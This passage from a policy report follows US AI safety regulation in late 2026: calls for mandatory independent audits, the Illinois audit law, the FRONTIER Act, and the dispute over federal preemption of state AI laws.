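On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for much more than the companies had. They argue that AI companies can't be trusted to set the rules for public safety, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. They therefore want the government to set binding safety standards, and say audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". They also want federal law to set a minimum and let states go further.

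Government standards would fix a weakness in Illinois's audits, which measure each company largely against its own promises. Deciding what those standards should require is difficult, and the letter doesn't propose specific tests. Some signatories are also prepared to compromise. The FRONTIER Act would limit state laws, but Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the letter, called it the "best proposal (so far)", according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

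A practical argument against mandates is that an early law may require companies to buy meaningless opinions if nobody knows how to judge a safeguard. A representative of the trade group TechNet told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Londono sees the companies' Joint Commitment as a path towards a self-regulatory standard.

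The NYU center replies that Illinois gave auditors until 2028 to prepare, and that checking whether a company followed its own framework is a fairly modest task. This is a good answer for Illinois, where auditors can compare written promises with records, but it is less persuasive for the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, which would have to estimate both a model's benefits and its catastrophic risks. CDT notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Legislators could reasonably require compliance audits now and phase in judgments of adequacy as the methods improve.

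### The federal bills in December 2026

None of this has become federal law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees in July.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce theirs unless it passes in the next few weeks. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

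Federal preemption of state AI laws remains the main dispute. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over it in early December. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or federal agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If EPIC is right, the state laws will stand unless Congress or the courts displace them. The new Congress will have about a year to act before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.
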